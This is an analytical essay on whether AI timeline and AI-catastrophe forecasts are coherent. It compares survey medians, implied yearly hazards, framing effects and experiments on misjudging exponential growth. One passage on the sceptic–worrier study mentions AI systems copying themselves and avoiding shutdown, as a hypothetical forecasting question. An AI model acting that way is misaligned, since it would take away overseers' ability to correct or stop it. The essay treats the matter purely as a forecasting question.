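| FAOL in 2023, median answers | 40 years | 70 years | 1.75 |
| Older survey, median answers | 10 years | 28 years | 2.8 |
| Seven doublings at an uncertain rate | 28 months | 49 months | 1.75 |

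The combined forecasts come close to a constant hazard. The median answers, which are from the fixed-probabilities group, imply a rising one.

A forecaster can reasonably assume a constant hazard if they think human-level AI depends on a discovery that might come in any year. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

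But a combined forecast can have this shape even if nobody believes in a constant hazard. Suppose ten experts are each certain of a different date: 4, 8, 12, 18, 24, 32, 42, 56, 80 and 120 years from now. Each thinks the hazard is zero until the chosen year and 100% in that year, the steepest possible rise. The average of their probabilities reaches 10% in year 4 and 50% in year 24. Between those years and for decades afterwards, it closely follows a constant hazard of about 2.9% a year.

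The researchers in the AI Impacts survey disagree nearly as much as these ten. Adamczewski pools the two questions and finds that a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers form one cluster near zero and another near 100%. The respondents don't seem to realise how widely their views differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

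Disagreement among forecasters also explains why the hazard falls late in the combined curves. After the dates optimists expect have passed, further increases in the average come from the sceptics' forecasts, which rise more slowly. A constant hazard that reaches 50% in 2047 would reach 80% in 2079, but the combined HLMI forecast doesn't reach 80% until 2110. For FAOL, a constant hazard would reach 80% in about 2225, but the combined forecast doesn't until 2843.

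The method of analysis might also have produced the pattern. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points and then averages the curves. Two parameters cannot match three points exactly, and some of the fits are bad. One respondent gave HLMI or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The hazard of a gamma distribution also eventually approaches a constant, whatever the respondent believed.

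Adamczewski tested how much this matters by fitting more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Many individual curves changed, but the combined forecast hardly did. The average answers in the fixed-years group follow a constant hazard even without a fitted curve. Most of the pattern therefore seems to come from averaging forecasts that disagree. When Adamczewski took the median of the curves instead of the mean, the forecast became more concentrated in every case he tried.

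*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between them. Readers can't separate the two from the pooled curve alone.

### How the dates have moved

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the FAOL date 48 years closer. These shifts may be less arbitrary than they look, because the wait fell by 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. A forecaster who decided that AI was improving about one and a half times as fast as they had thought would shorten every wait by the same proportion, so the most distant dates would move by the most years. The near-term forecasts fit this pattern, since they moved much less in years. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by an average of one year, and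 for 11 of them it moved back.

Most respondents were new each time, so the combined date could shift without anyone changing their mind. A 2019 survey partly addressed this by recontacting people who had taken part in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on 296 researchers, including 49 whose answers the team could match to the ones they gave in 2016. The combined forecast of researchers contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. For those contacted again, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076.

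If these 49 people had assumed a constant hazard and learned nothing new, three years would have moved their date from 2062 to 2065. They moved it by 14 years, though a few changed answers can cause a shift that large in so small a group. The wider 2019 sample also expected many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, its date for a bestselling novel by an AI was 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. Researchers can apparently become more optimistic about many milestones without becoming more optimistic about human-level AI.

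LEAP asked its panelists about AGI in spring 2026, defining it as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

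The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, though people will quote it without that condition. The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, so their overall probability is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% around 2058. These figures imply a hazard of 2.1% a year up to 2050 and 2.2% a year from then until 2100. The experts' medians therefore fit a constant hazard almost exactly, but disagreement among the experts could have produced that pattern.

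It's harder to say how far LEAP's dates have moved, because the 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 that was published when the institute launched the panel in 2025 can't serve as a baseline. *Introducing LEAP* reported it as the average expert's probability that AI would be doing years of research in days or weeks. As a reader pointed out, panelists had instead predicted how the panel would later classify the progress that had occurred, and the average of those predictions isn't the probability of the rapid scenario. The panel's short-range forecasts, however, have tended to be too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and the institute soon concluded that this was a substantial underestimate.

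Forecasts have moved most on Metaculus. Ord's graph shows the average forecast of the time until AGI dropping from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. In July 2026, the platform's median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away.

A coherent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now. A long series of revisions in the same direction is therefore suspicious. But one large revision is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it seems. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and a median arrival date 50 years away gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving within ten years. If five years later the median is only five years away, the probability for that same date has risen to 50%. A coherent forecaster can expect a rise like this up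 to 26% of the time, since 26% of 50% is already 13%, so it doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. The surveys and Metaculus also reacted to the same news, including the release of ChatGPT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than several independent revisions would be.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The formula for turning growth into a date assumes a constant doubling time. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, the doubling time may shrink before they reach the target, and a forecaster who ignores this will give dates that are too late.

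The size of the effect depends on when the speed-up starts. In the example above, the horizon takes 28 months to grow from 16 hours to 2,000. If progress becomes three times as fast once AI can handle month-long projects (about 167 hours), reaching that point still takes 13.5 months, but the remaining growth takes five months instead of 14, for a total of about 18 months.

In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely such a threefold acceleration was. They had to judge whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by growth in effective compute, which combines increases in computing power with improvements in algorithms. This growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the computing power behind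 an older model to match a newer one without better algorithms.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked for their forecasts if tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, and the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups said that a superhuman score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would hardly change their forecasts, because many of them expected it anyway. This reasoning is sound, since a forecast should already take expected evidence into account.

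The small change in the experts' forecast is more puzzling. Anyone who gave both answers would have to be nearly certain that AI would pass the month-long test, or think that passing it would barely change the chance of acceleration. With only eight experts, though, the two medians may have come from different people. METR calls the results suggestive and notes that some participants may have understood the definitions differently.

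Participants thought AI might speed up its own development, but probably wouldn't. Allowing for that possibility mostly affects the early part of a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress will be three times as fast from the start, and an 80% chance that the doubling time will stay at seven months. Their 10% date is 16 months away, but their 50% date is still 49 months away, the same as if they had ignored acceleration. So a forecaster can take self-improvement seriously and still give a late median date.

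The AI Impacts surveys are less clear on this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 saw a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement within two years after HLMI. That improvement would come after HLMI, so it can't bring the HLMI date forward. In 2023, the combined forecasts had AI writing a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years and HLMI arriving only five years after that. The five-year gap is consistent with a large acceleration, but it may only reflect that different groups of people answered each question.

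All of these answers predate the recent changes in how AI companies work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did on its own, with only broad human supervision, grew from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each human workday, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

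These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research progresses. If AI instantly did the tasks that used to take up half of a researcher's time, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take just as long. According to the same paper, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten puts a 50% chance on AI being able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, and thinks self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power or become extremely fast.

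### The case for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. His first reason is that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. A forecaster who predicts a window of a few years has to assume that most of the experts whose estimates fall outside it are wrong, even though those experts come from several fields and have evidence that no single person can fully judge.

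His second reason is that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario AI 2027, is usually counted among those with the shortest timelines. In the forecast Ord quotes, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within about a year, a median of 2030, and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will reach that level by then. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred.

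Kokotajlo's forecast is also useful because it comes from one person, so disagreement between people cannot have shaped it. Ord divides it by presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. The hazard, which is the chance that AI arrives during a term if it has not arrived before, is therefore 28%, then 49%, then 35%. It rises at first, as it should for someone watching a trend approach a threshold. It falls later because, if the trend passes the threshold and nothing happens, the trend was probably a poor guide. One careful forecaster can therefore produce both of the patterns found in the surveys.

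Ord's first argument assumes that the experts who disagree have roughly equal judgement. Someone with good reason to trust one method over the others can justify a narrower range, and experts' poor record on AI benchmarks is some reason to discount the slowest forecasts. But the fact that everyone's dates have moved closer does not show that they will keep doing so. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's dates have moved later, while those of Ege Erdil, who expected slower progress, have moved earlier.

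A broad forecast is also hard to test, because few outcomes would count against it. 2029 and 2120 both fall inside Ord's range, for example. Readers can still test the forecaster by scoring the probability given to each year as it passes, but this takes many years and many forecasters. Ord worries more about forecasts that name a single year. He says most people take that year as the date from which they may complain that the prediction has failed.

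### Incoherence or uncertainty

The framing effects are the best evidence that these forecasts are incoherent. Random assignment rules out the possibility that one group knew more or expected less, and 30% and 50% can't both be the right answer for the same 20 years. However, the effects only show incoherence between groups, because no respondent saw both forms of the question. Adamczewski suggests that expert opinion on these dates may be unstable or not even well defined, so respondents work out a new answer to whichever question they get. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger but is weaker evidence of incoherence, because the two questions differ in more than their form.

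Sensible people who disagree, or who are unsure which of several theories is right, would produce a nearly constant hazard, wide ranges and large revisions, so these patterns do not by themselves show an error in reasoning. The surveys also cannot show whether growth bias makes the dates too late, because a researcher who says 2060 may have extended progress in a straight line, may expect the trend to slow down, or may define human-level AI to include surgery and plumbing.

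A survey could separate these possibilities by asking each person for a target, a present level, an expected doubling time and a date, since the formula gives the date implied by the other three answers. For someone who accepts 2,000 hours as the target, starts from 16 hours in 2026 and expects a steady doubling every seven months, that date is 2030. If the person instead answers 2060, researchers could ask whether they had noticed the discrepancy.

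## Do estimates of AI catastrophe add up over time?

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 3% by 2100 may think the danger is the same every year, or that nearly all of it falls in one decade. Probabilities for several dates would distinguish these views, because they imply a hazard for each period between the dates. The XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, asked for probabilities of this kind.

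### The hazards implied by the XPT

The XPT asked superforecasters and AI experts about catastrophe and extinction. It defined a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and it counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

If a forecaster gives probability P₁ by one date and P₂ by another date n years later, the yearly hazard in between is

1 − ((1 − P₂) ÷ (1 − P₁))^(1/n)

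For example, the experts' medians for catastrophe, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, imply a hazard of 0.15% a year between those years. The table applies the formula to the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports, counting time from the end of October 2022, when the forecasts closed.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly hazard to 2030 | Yearly hazard 2031–2050 | Yearly hazard 2051–2100 |
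|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

All four hazards rise steeply after 2030, which is the opposite of temporal scope insensitivity. If the hazards for catastrophe had stayed at their early levels, the superforecasters' probability by 2100 would have been 0.1% instead of 2.13%, and the experts' would have been 3.3% instead of 12%. A rising hazard makes sense if someone thinks today's AI could not kill hundreds of millions of people but later systems might. The participants' written arguments fit this reading, since they centred on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time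 and whether it would have the means to do such harm.

The superforecasters' answers on other dangers suggest that they did not just pick a much bigger number for each later date. The yearly risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, should hardly change over 80 years, and their medians imply a hazard of about 0.00005% a year in the first two periods and 0.00006% in the last. The implied hazard for a nuclear catastrophe is also fairly steady, at 0.06%, 0.07% and 0.04% a year.

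### Does the danger fall after 2050?

Three of the four AI hazards decline after 2050. Forecasters may expect the most dangerous years to come soon after advanced AI arrives, or society to get better at controlling it. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes economic models in which people value survival more, relative to extra income, as they grow richer, so society moves resources from growth to safety. Forecasters who are unsure how dangerous AI is should also lower their estimate of the hazard after several safe decades. Alternatively, forecasters may have raised their last answer too little.

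Disagreement between forecasters is less likely to be the cause here than it was for averages. If each forecaster assumes a different constant hazard and compounds it correctly, their probabilities will rank in the same order for 2030 and 2100. The same person then gives the median for both years, so the group's median compounds at that person's hazard. But real forecasters also disagree about when the danger will come, so the medians for 2030 and 2100 may come from different people.

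The fall in hazard after 2050 is small, and part of the sample doesn't show it. If the experts' hazard for 2031–2050 had continued, their probability of catastrophe by 2100 would have been 16% instead of 12%. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting other people's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Among the fifth of each group who did this best, the hazard keeps rising after 2050, from 0.023% to 0.028% a year for superforecasters and from 0.024% to 0.051% for experts. These subgroups contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts.

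Clancy made the same conversion for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. He wanted to know whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk that people will use it to engineer deadly viruses. He calls the period after such viruses become possible the "time of perils".

| Yearly hazard of a pandemic | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
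| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Clancy considers these figures weak evidence for a time of perils, because most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians and only 14 biosecurity experts took part. Another reason for caution is that the experts' answers imply a similar rise and fall in the hazard from natural pandemics, which engineered viruses don't cause. Better medicine might explain the fall, but so might a tendency to add too little probability for the most distant date.

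The experts' estimated hazard for natural pandemics rises by half after 2030, while the AI hazards rise at least fivefold, so a habit in how people answer is unlikely to explain the whole AI rise. After 2050, some of the AI hazards fall by about a fifth to a third. The same habit could easily explain falls that small, since the hazard for natural pandemics falls by two-thirds.

### Why waiting won't settle the dispute soon

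Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. But people who expect the hazard to rise would produce the same pattern. The rise was steeper among the less worried superforecasters, whose median for catastrophe was 213 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, compared with 34 times for the experts.

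Unless a catastrophe happens, events will provide little evidence about which group was right. The superforecasters' median gives a 99.99% chance of avoiding one through the end of 2030, and the experts' gives 99.65%. If none happens by then, someone who thought the two groups equally likely to be right should barely change their mind. Even if the century passes without one, the odds would favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1. The XPT's short-range questions haven't settled the matter either, since the two groups did about equally well on them overall.

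### What if AGI arrives by 2070?

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The median estimates were 1% and 3% among superforecasters, and 6% and 7% among the 23 AI experts who answered.

The experts apparently expect a disaster to come early or not at all. Their medians imply a 1.1% chance of extinction in the century after 2100 if humanity survives until then. The superforecasters' medians imply 2.0%, although they gave a far lower probability for the period before 2100. The superforecasters' answers are consistent with a constant hazard. If AGI arrives in 2050, a 1% risk by 2100 and a 2% risk over the following century both amount to about 0.02% a year.

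The Forecasting Research Institute notes that superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI by 2100, from 0.225% to 1%, when told to assume AGI. But the follow-up question did not name AI as the cause of extinction. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament's median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts on all subjects. After assuming AGI, superforecasters also gave 1% and AI experts gave 6%, so the change in the question may account for much of the increase.

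### Human extinction over 500 years

Members of the public may compound risk less well than people who enter forecasting tournaments. In July 2018, an online survey asked 395 Americans how likely humans were to go extinct from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years. Each person answered for all three periods, in random order. The table compares their answers with the compounding formula.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
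|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Constant hazard from the 50-year median | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Average answer | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Constant hazard from the 50-year average | 8% | 15.4% | 56.6% |

The medians rise faster than they would under a constant hazard, and the averages rise more slowly, at least by 500 years. A researcher could therefore use this survey's medians to argue that people overreact to longer periods, or its averages to argue that they underreact.

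The averages level off because people disagreed so much. The standard deviation on the 50-year question was 16 percentage points. The same average and spread would result if four-fifths of the respondents thought extinction impossible and the rest gave it a 40% chance. If they all compounded the risk perfectly, the group's averages would be 12.8% for 100 years and 19.9% for 500. Both actual averages were higher, so they don't show that people failed to raise their probabilities enough.

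The medians are a better guide to the typical respondent, though rounding affects them. About a third of respondents gave extinction within 50 years a 0% chance, and few used numbers between 0 and 1%. Someone who answered 1% may have meant as much as 1.5%, which compounds to 3% over 100 years and 14% over 500, still below the medians of 5% and 20%. Most of the rise beyond compounding comes between 50 and 100 years, since 5% per century compounds to 23% over 500 years, close to the median answer. People may expect the danger to grow as technology advances, or they may have picked three round numbers that seemed suitably far apart. Many said afterwards that they had rarely or never thought about the subject.

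### Sceptics and worriers over a thousand years

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the study of AI risk with the longest horizon. They brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the two sides discussed their reasons and looked for questions that might resolve the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

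By the end, the sceptics gave a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave 20%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

But the two questions covered different outcomes. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The thousand-year question also counted a 50% fall in the population, or people rating their own well-being below 4 out of 10 on average. A world where most people are alive but miserable would count as severe harm but not as an existential catastrophe. One reader of the study, whose views were otherwise close to the worried group's, thought extinction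 was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

The worried group's answers imply that they expect the danger to be concentrated in this century. If the yearly risk were constant and the total reached 40% over a thousand years, the total by 2100 would be only 3.9%. This group gave 20% by 2100 for the narrower outcome, and would presumably have given at least as much for the broader one.

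Rosenberg and colleagues don't report the sceptics' probability of severe harm by 2100, so we can't tell whether the sceptics expect the hazard to rise, fall or stay constant. A constant hazard that reaches 30% in a thousand years would reach 2.7% by 2100. A lower estimate for 2100 would imply that they expect the hazard to rise, and a higher one that they expect it to fall. We can't use their 0.12% for this comparison because it leaves out most kinds of severe harm.

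Other evidence also suggests that the groups disagree about speed. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) report in *#200*, a podcast interview with the economist Ezra Karger, that sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, while the worried group gave 88%. Karger, who helped run the study, concludes that both sides are concerned about AI but disagree strongly about when the harm would come. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

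According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups disagreed not only about timing but also about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The best short-term question they found was about whether AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and they expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030. Karger compares the problem to distinguishing a flat line from the start of an exponential curve.

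### When the answer format matters more than the period

The wording of a question can change estimates of extinction far more than the length of the period does. Karger tells Rodriguez and Harris that 912 college graduates, surveyed alongside the XPT, gave median estimates of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. The institute then showed the same people examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

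The estimate for any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. If the yearly risk stays constant, extending the period from eight years to 78 multiplies a small risk by less than ten. Even the steepest rise in the XPT, in the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, was by a factor of 3,800 from the forecast for 2030 to the one for 2100.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop. In a follow-up, it removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have been using the number to say "very unlikely", as people also do with percentages. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

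Readers of the XPT announcement proposed a better test. It would show some people the rare events as percentages and others the odds of more common events. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the alternative format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups have more practice with small probabilities, and many of their members had already thought about extinction, so the format might affect them less.

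The hazards in the XPT table may be inaccurate even if their pattern over time is right. If the percentage format makes every answer ten times too high, every hazard will also be about ten times too high but will still rise and fall in the same places. The pattern changes only if the format distorts some periods more than others. This is possible, because people who treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer will exaggerate the risk most for short periods, where it is lowest. The hazard calculated from their answers will then rise more slowly than they expect.

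### Estimates from 2026

More recent surveys rarely allow the same calculation, because most report a probability for a single date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts on the LEAP panel estimated the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause one by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

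The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The two panels contain different people, so the difference between their estimates doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A constant hazard of 0.38% a year would produce that total. But their median date for AGI was 2033, so few of them probably expect the hazard to be constant. If 20 of the 25 percentage points fall between 2031 and 2045, the hazard is 1.5% a year in that period and about 0.1% a year afterwards. Many of the respondents chose their careers because they were worried about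 such risks, so their estimates don't represent AI experts in general.

A lower threshold for catastrophe produces much higher short-term estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A 10% chance over five years is an annual hazard of 2.1%, about 50 times the XPT experts' hazard up to 2030. The two estimates are compatible because the newer study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, whereas the XPT required about 800 million deaths.

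### Is AI risk neglected because it looks small each year?

People may neglect a risk that looks small in any one year, as motorists who think about one trip at a time may not bother with a seat belt. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.2% every year. A government with a four-year term faces a total risk of 0.8% and may decide that other problems are more urgent. Its successors can all reason the same way, yet the risk over 80 years is 15%. This argument implies that people would take the risk more seriously if they were told the figure for the whole century, just as more people chose insurance when they were told the 30-year risk of a flood.

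The calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant. Clancy makes a similar assumption in his economic model, where each year has the same chance of a change so large that past trends stop being useful. The change could be nuclear war, human extinction or explosive growth driven by AI. If the yearly chance is 2%, the chance that past trends still hold after a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Clancy uses this assumption as a simple way to give less weight to distant effects that nobody can predict well. It is not evidence that the danger from AI is the same every year, and the XPT medians suggest that forecasters expect it to vary greatly.

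A rising hazard strengthens the original worry in one respect. Someone who took the superforecasters' yearly hazard up to 2030 and compounded it correctly until 2100 would get 0.1%, less than a twentieth of the superforecasters' own figure. The compounding formula accounts for the number of years but assumes a constant hazard, so the total is too low if the yearly figure comes from before the danger begins.

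The years may not be independent either. The danger from AI may depend on a single unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control systems more capable than people, whereas a driver's risk on one trip has little to do with the outcome of the last. Suppose that AGI has a 2.2% chance of arriving each year and a 10% chance of being uncontrollable, in which case it causes a catastrophe at once. The hazard starts at 0.22% a year. Compounding this figure gives a 16% risk over 80 years and 89% over a thousand. The correct answers are 8% and 10%, because the total can't exceed the 10% chance that AGI is uncontrollable. A small yearly risk therefore doesn't imply a large cumulative one unless the danger recurs each year.

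There is also little evidence that low estimates cause neglect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked XPT participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, or a $50 billion budget among several risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first when they divided the $50 billion after the tournament. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

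In the 2018 survey, people who thought extinction more likely tended to want the government to give it higher priority, but the correlation was only 0.19 for the 50-year estimates and 0.18 for the 100- and 500-year ones. If people neglected extinction mainly because the risk looked small over short periods, the correlation should have been stronger for the longer periods, but it was not.

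## Which methods reduce these errors, and which overcorrect?

The surest way to prevent compounding errors is to do the calculation for people, as researchers did when they stated the 30-year risk of a flood instead of the yearly risk. But someone still has to supply the rate, and a correct calculation from a wrong rate can be further from the truth than a rough guess. Other remedies change how the figures are presented or what the question asks for.

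### Doubling times and dates

People understand growth better when it is stated as a doubling time than as a percentage. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele randomly divided 459 Swiss students into four groups and described an imaginary outbreak that started with 974 cases. Two groups read the daily growth rates, 26% without countermeasures and 9% with them, and two read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. In each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the other how long the outbreak would take to reach a million cases.

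| Question | Correct answer | Median, growth rates | Median, doubling times | Underestimated growth or benefit, growth rates | Underestimated growth or benefit, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, fast outbreak | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Cases, slow outbreak | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Cases prevented by slowing it | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |
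| Days to a million, fast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% | 21% |
| Days to a million, slow | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54% | 28% |
| Days gained by slowing it | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44% | 36% |

The fast outbreak doubles ten times in 30 days. Students who read growth rates gave a median answer equivalent to about four doublings, while those who read doubling times gave one equivalent to about eight. For the slow outbreak, reading doubling times raised the median slightly above the correct answer.

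Doubling times did not make the students' estimates more consistent. Among students who estimated the prevented cases first, 76% of those who read doubling times and 66% of those who read growth rates gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts for the two outbreaks.

Asking students for the date when the outbreak would reach a million cases worked even better, although they could also learn from the question that it would reach that number. Asking for dates does not eliminate the error among professional forecasters, since the LEAP panel's median dates for an eight-hour time horizon were still later than the measured doubling times imply.

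### Warnings and intermediate steps

Warning people about the bias helps only a little, and even people who know about it can show it. Most of Schonger and Sele's students who estimated cases in the fast outbreak guessed too low, although most of them later said that other participants had guessed too low. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast told some Americans that many people forget how the virus speeds up, and that cases were doubling every three days. This reduced but did not remove the bias in their estimates of recent case numbers.

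Breaking the forecast into steps had a larger effect. Lammers and his colleagues gave all participants the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and asked for the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number on four dates in between, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the other half. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the experiment with 124 German politics students and found a difference of 142%. They also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10–15% of the respondents answered carelessly or at random, which would have inflated the estimates. In their own experiment, they told only the group working in steps to double the number every three days, which made that group's task easier.

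Higher estimates were not necessarily more accurate. The German students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 on 25 March, and had to estimate the count for 9 April. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million, but growth slowed and the actual count was about 460,000, so that estimate would have been 3.5 times too high. Adding 25,000 every three days gives 175,000, which is closer, though 2.6 times too low.

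### Logarithmic scales and tables

Growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so people can extend it by eye. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this helps, partly because their tasks differed.

*Is my visualization better than yours?* compared the two tasks using 95 students in Vilnius, who saw case numbers for three countries on either a logarithmic or a linear scale. When asked which of two countries' paths the third would follow, 96% of students with the logarithmic graph chose correctly, compared with 60% of those with the linear one. But only 42% of the logarithmic group read a value off the graph correctly, compared with 86% of the linear group. Many in the logarithmic group took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when it is about 300.

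Forecasts improved after students saw two slides of instruction. On the linear scale, where the correct forecast was 640 cases, the average rose from 282 to 406 among language students and from 414 to 615 among computer science students. However, every student saw the slides and answered the same questions twice, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

The largest experiment counts against logarithmic scales. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 Americans the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 on a linear or logarithmic graph, and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. Their regressions imply that 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. When the graphs showed an invented disease, which nobody could know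 about from the news, the gap widened to 92% versus 10%. The logarithmic group also predicted too many deaths for the following week.

Misreading the axis could explain those high predictions. The true figure for 25 April was 54,256, which lies 73% of the way from 10,000 to 100,000 on a logarithmic axis. Someone who extended the curve perfectly but read the axis as linear would have predicted 76,000.

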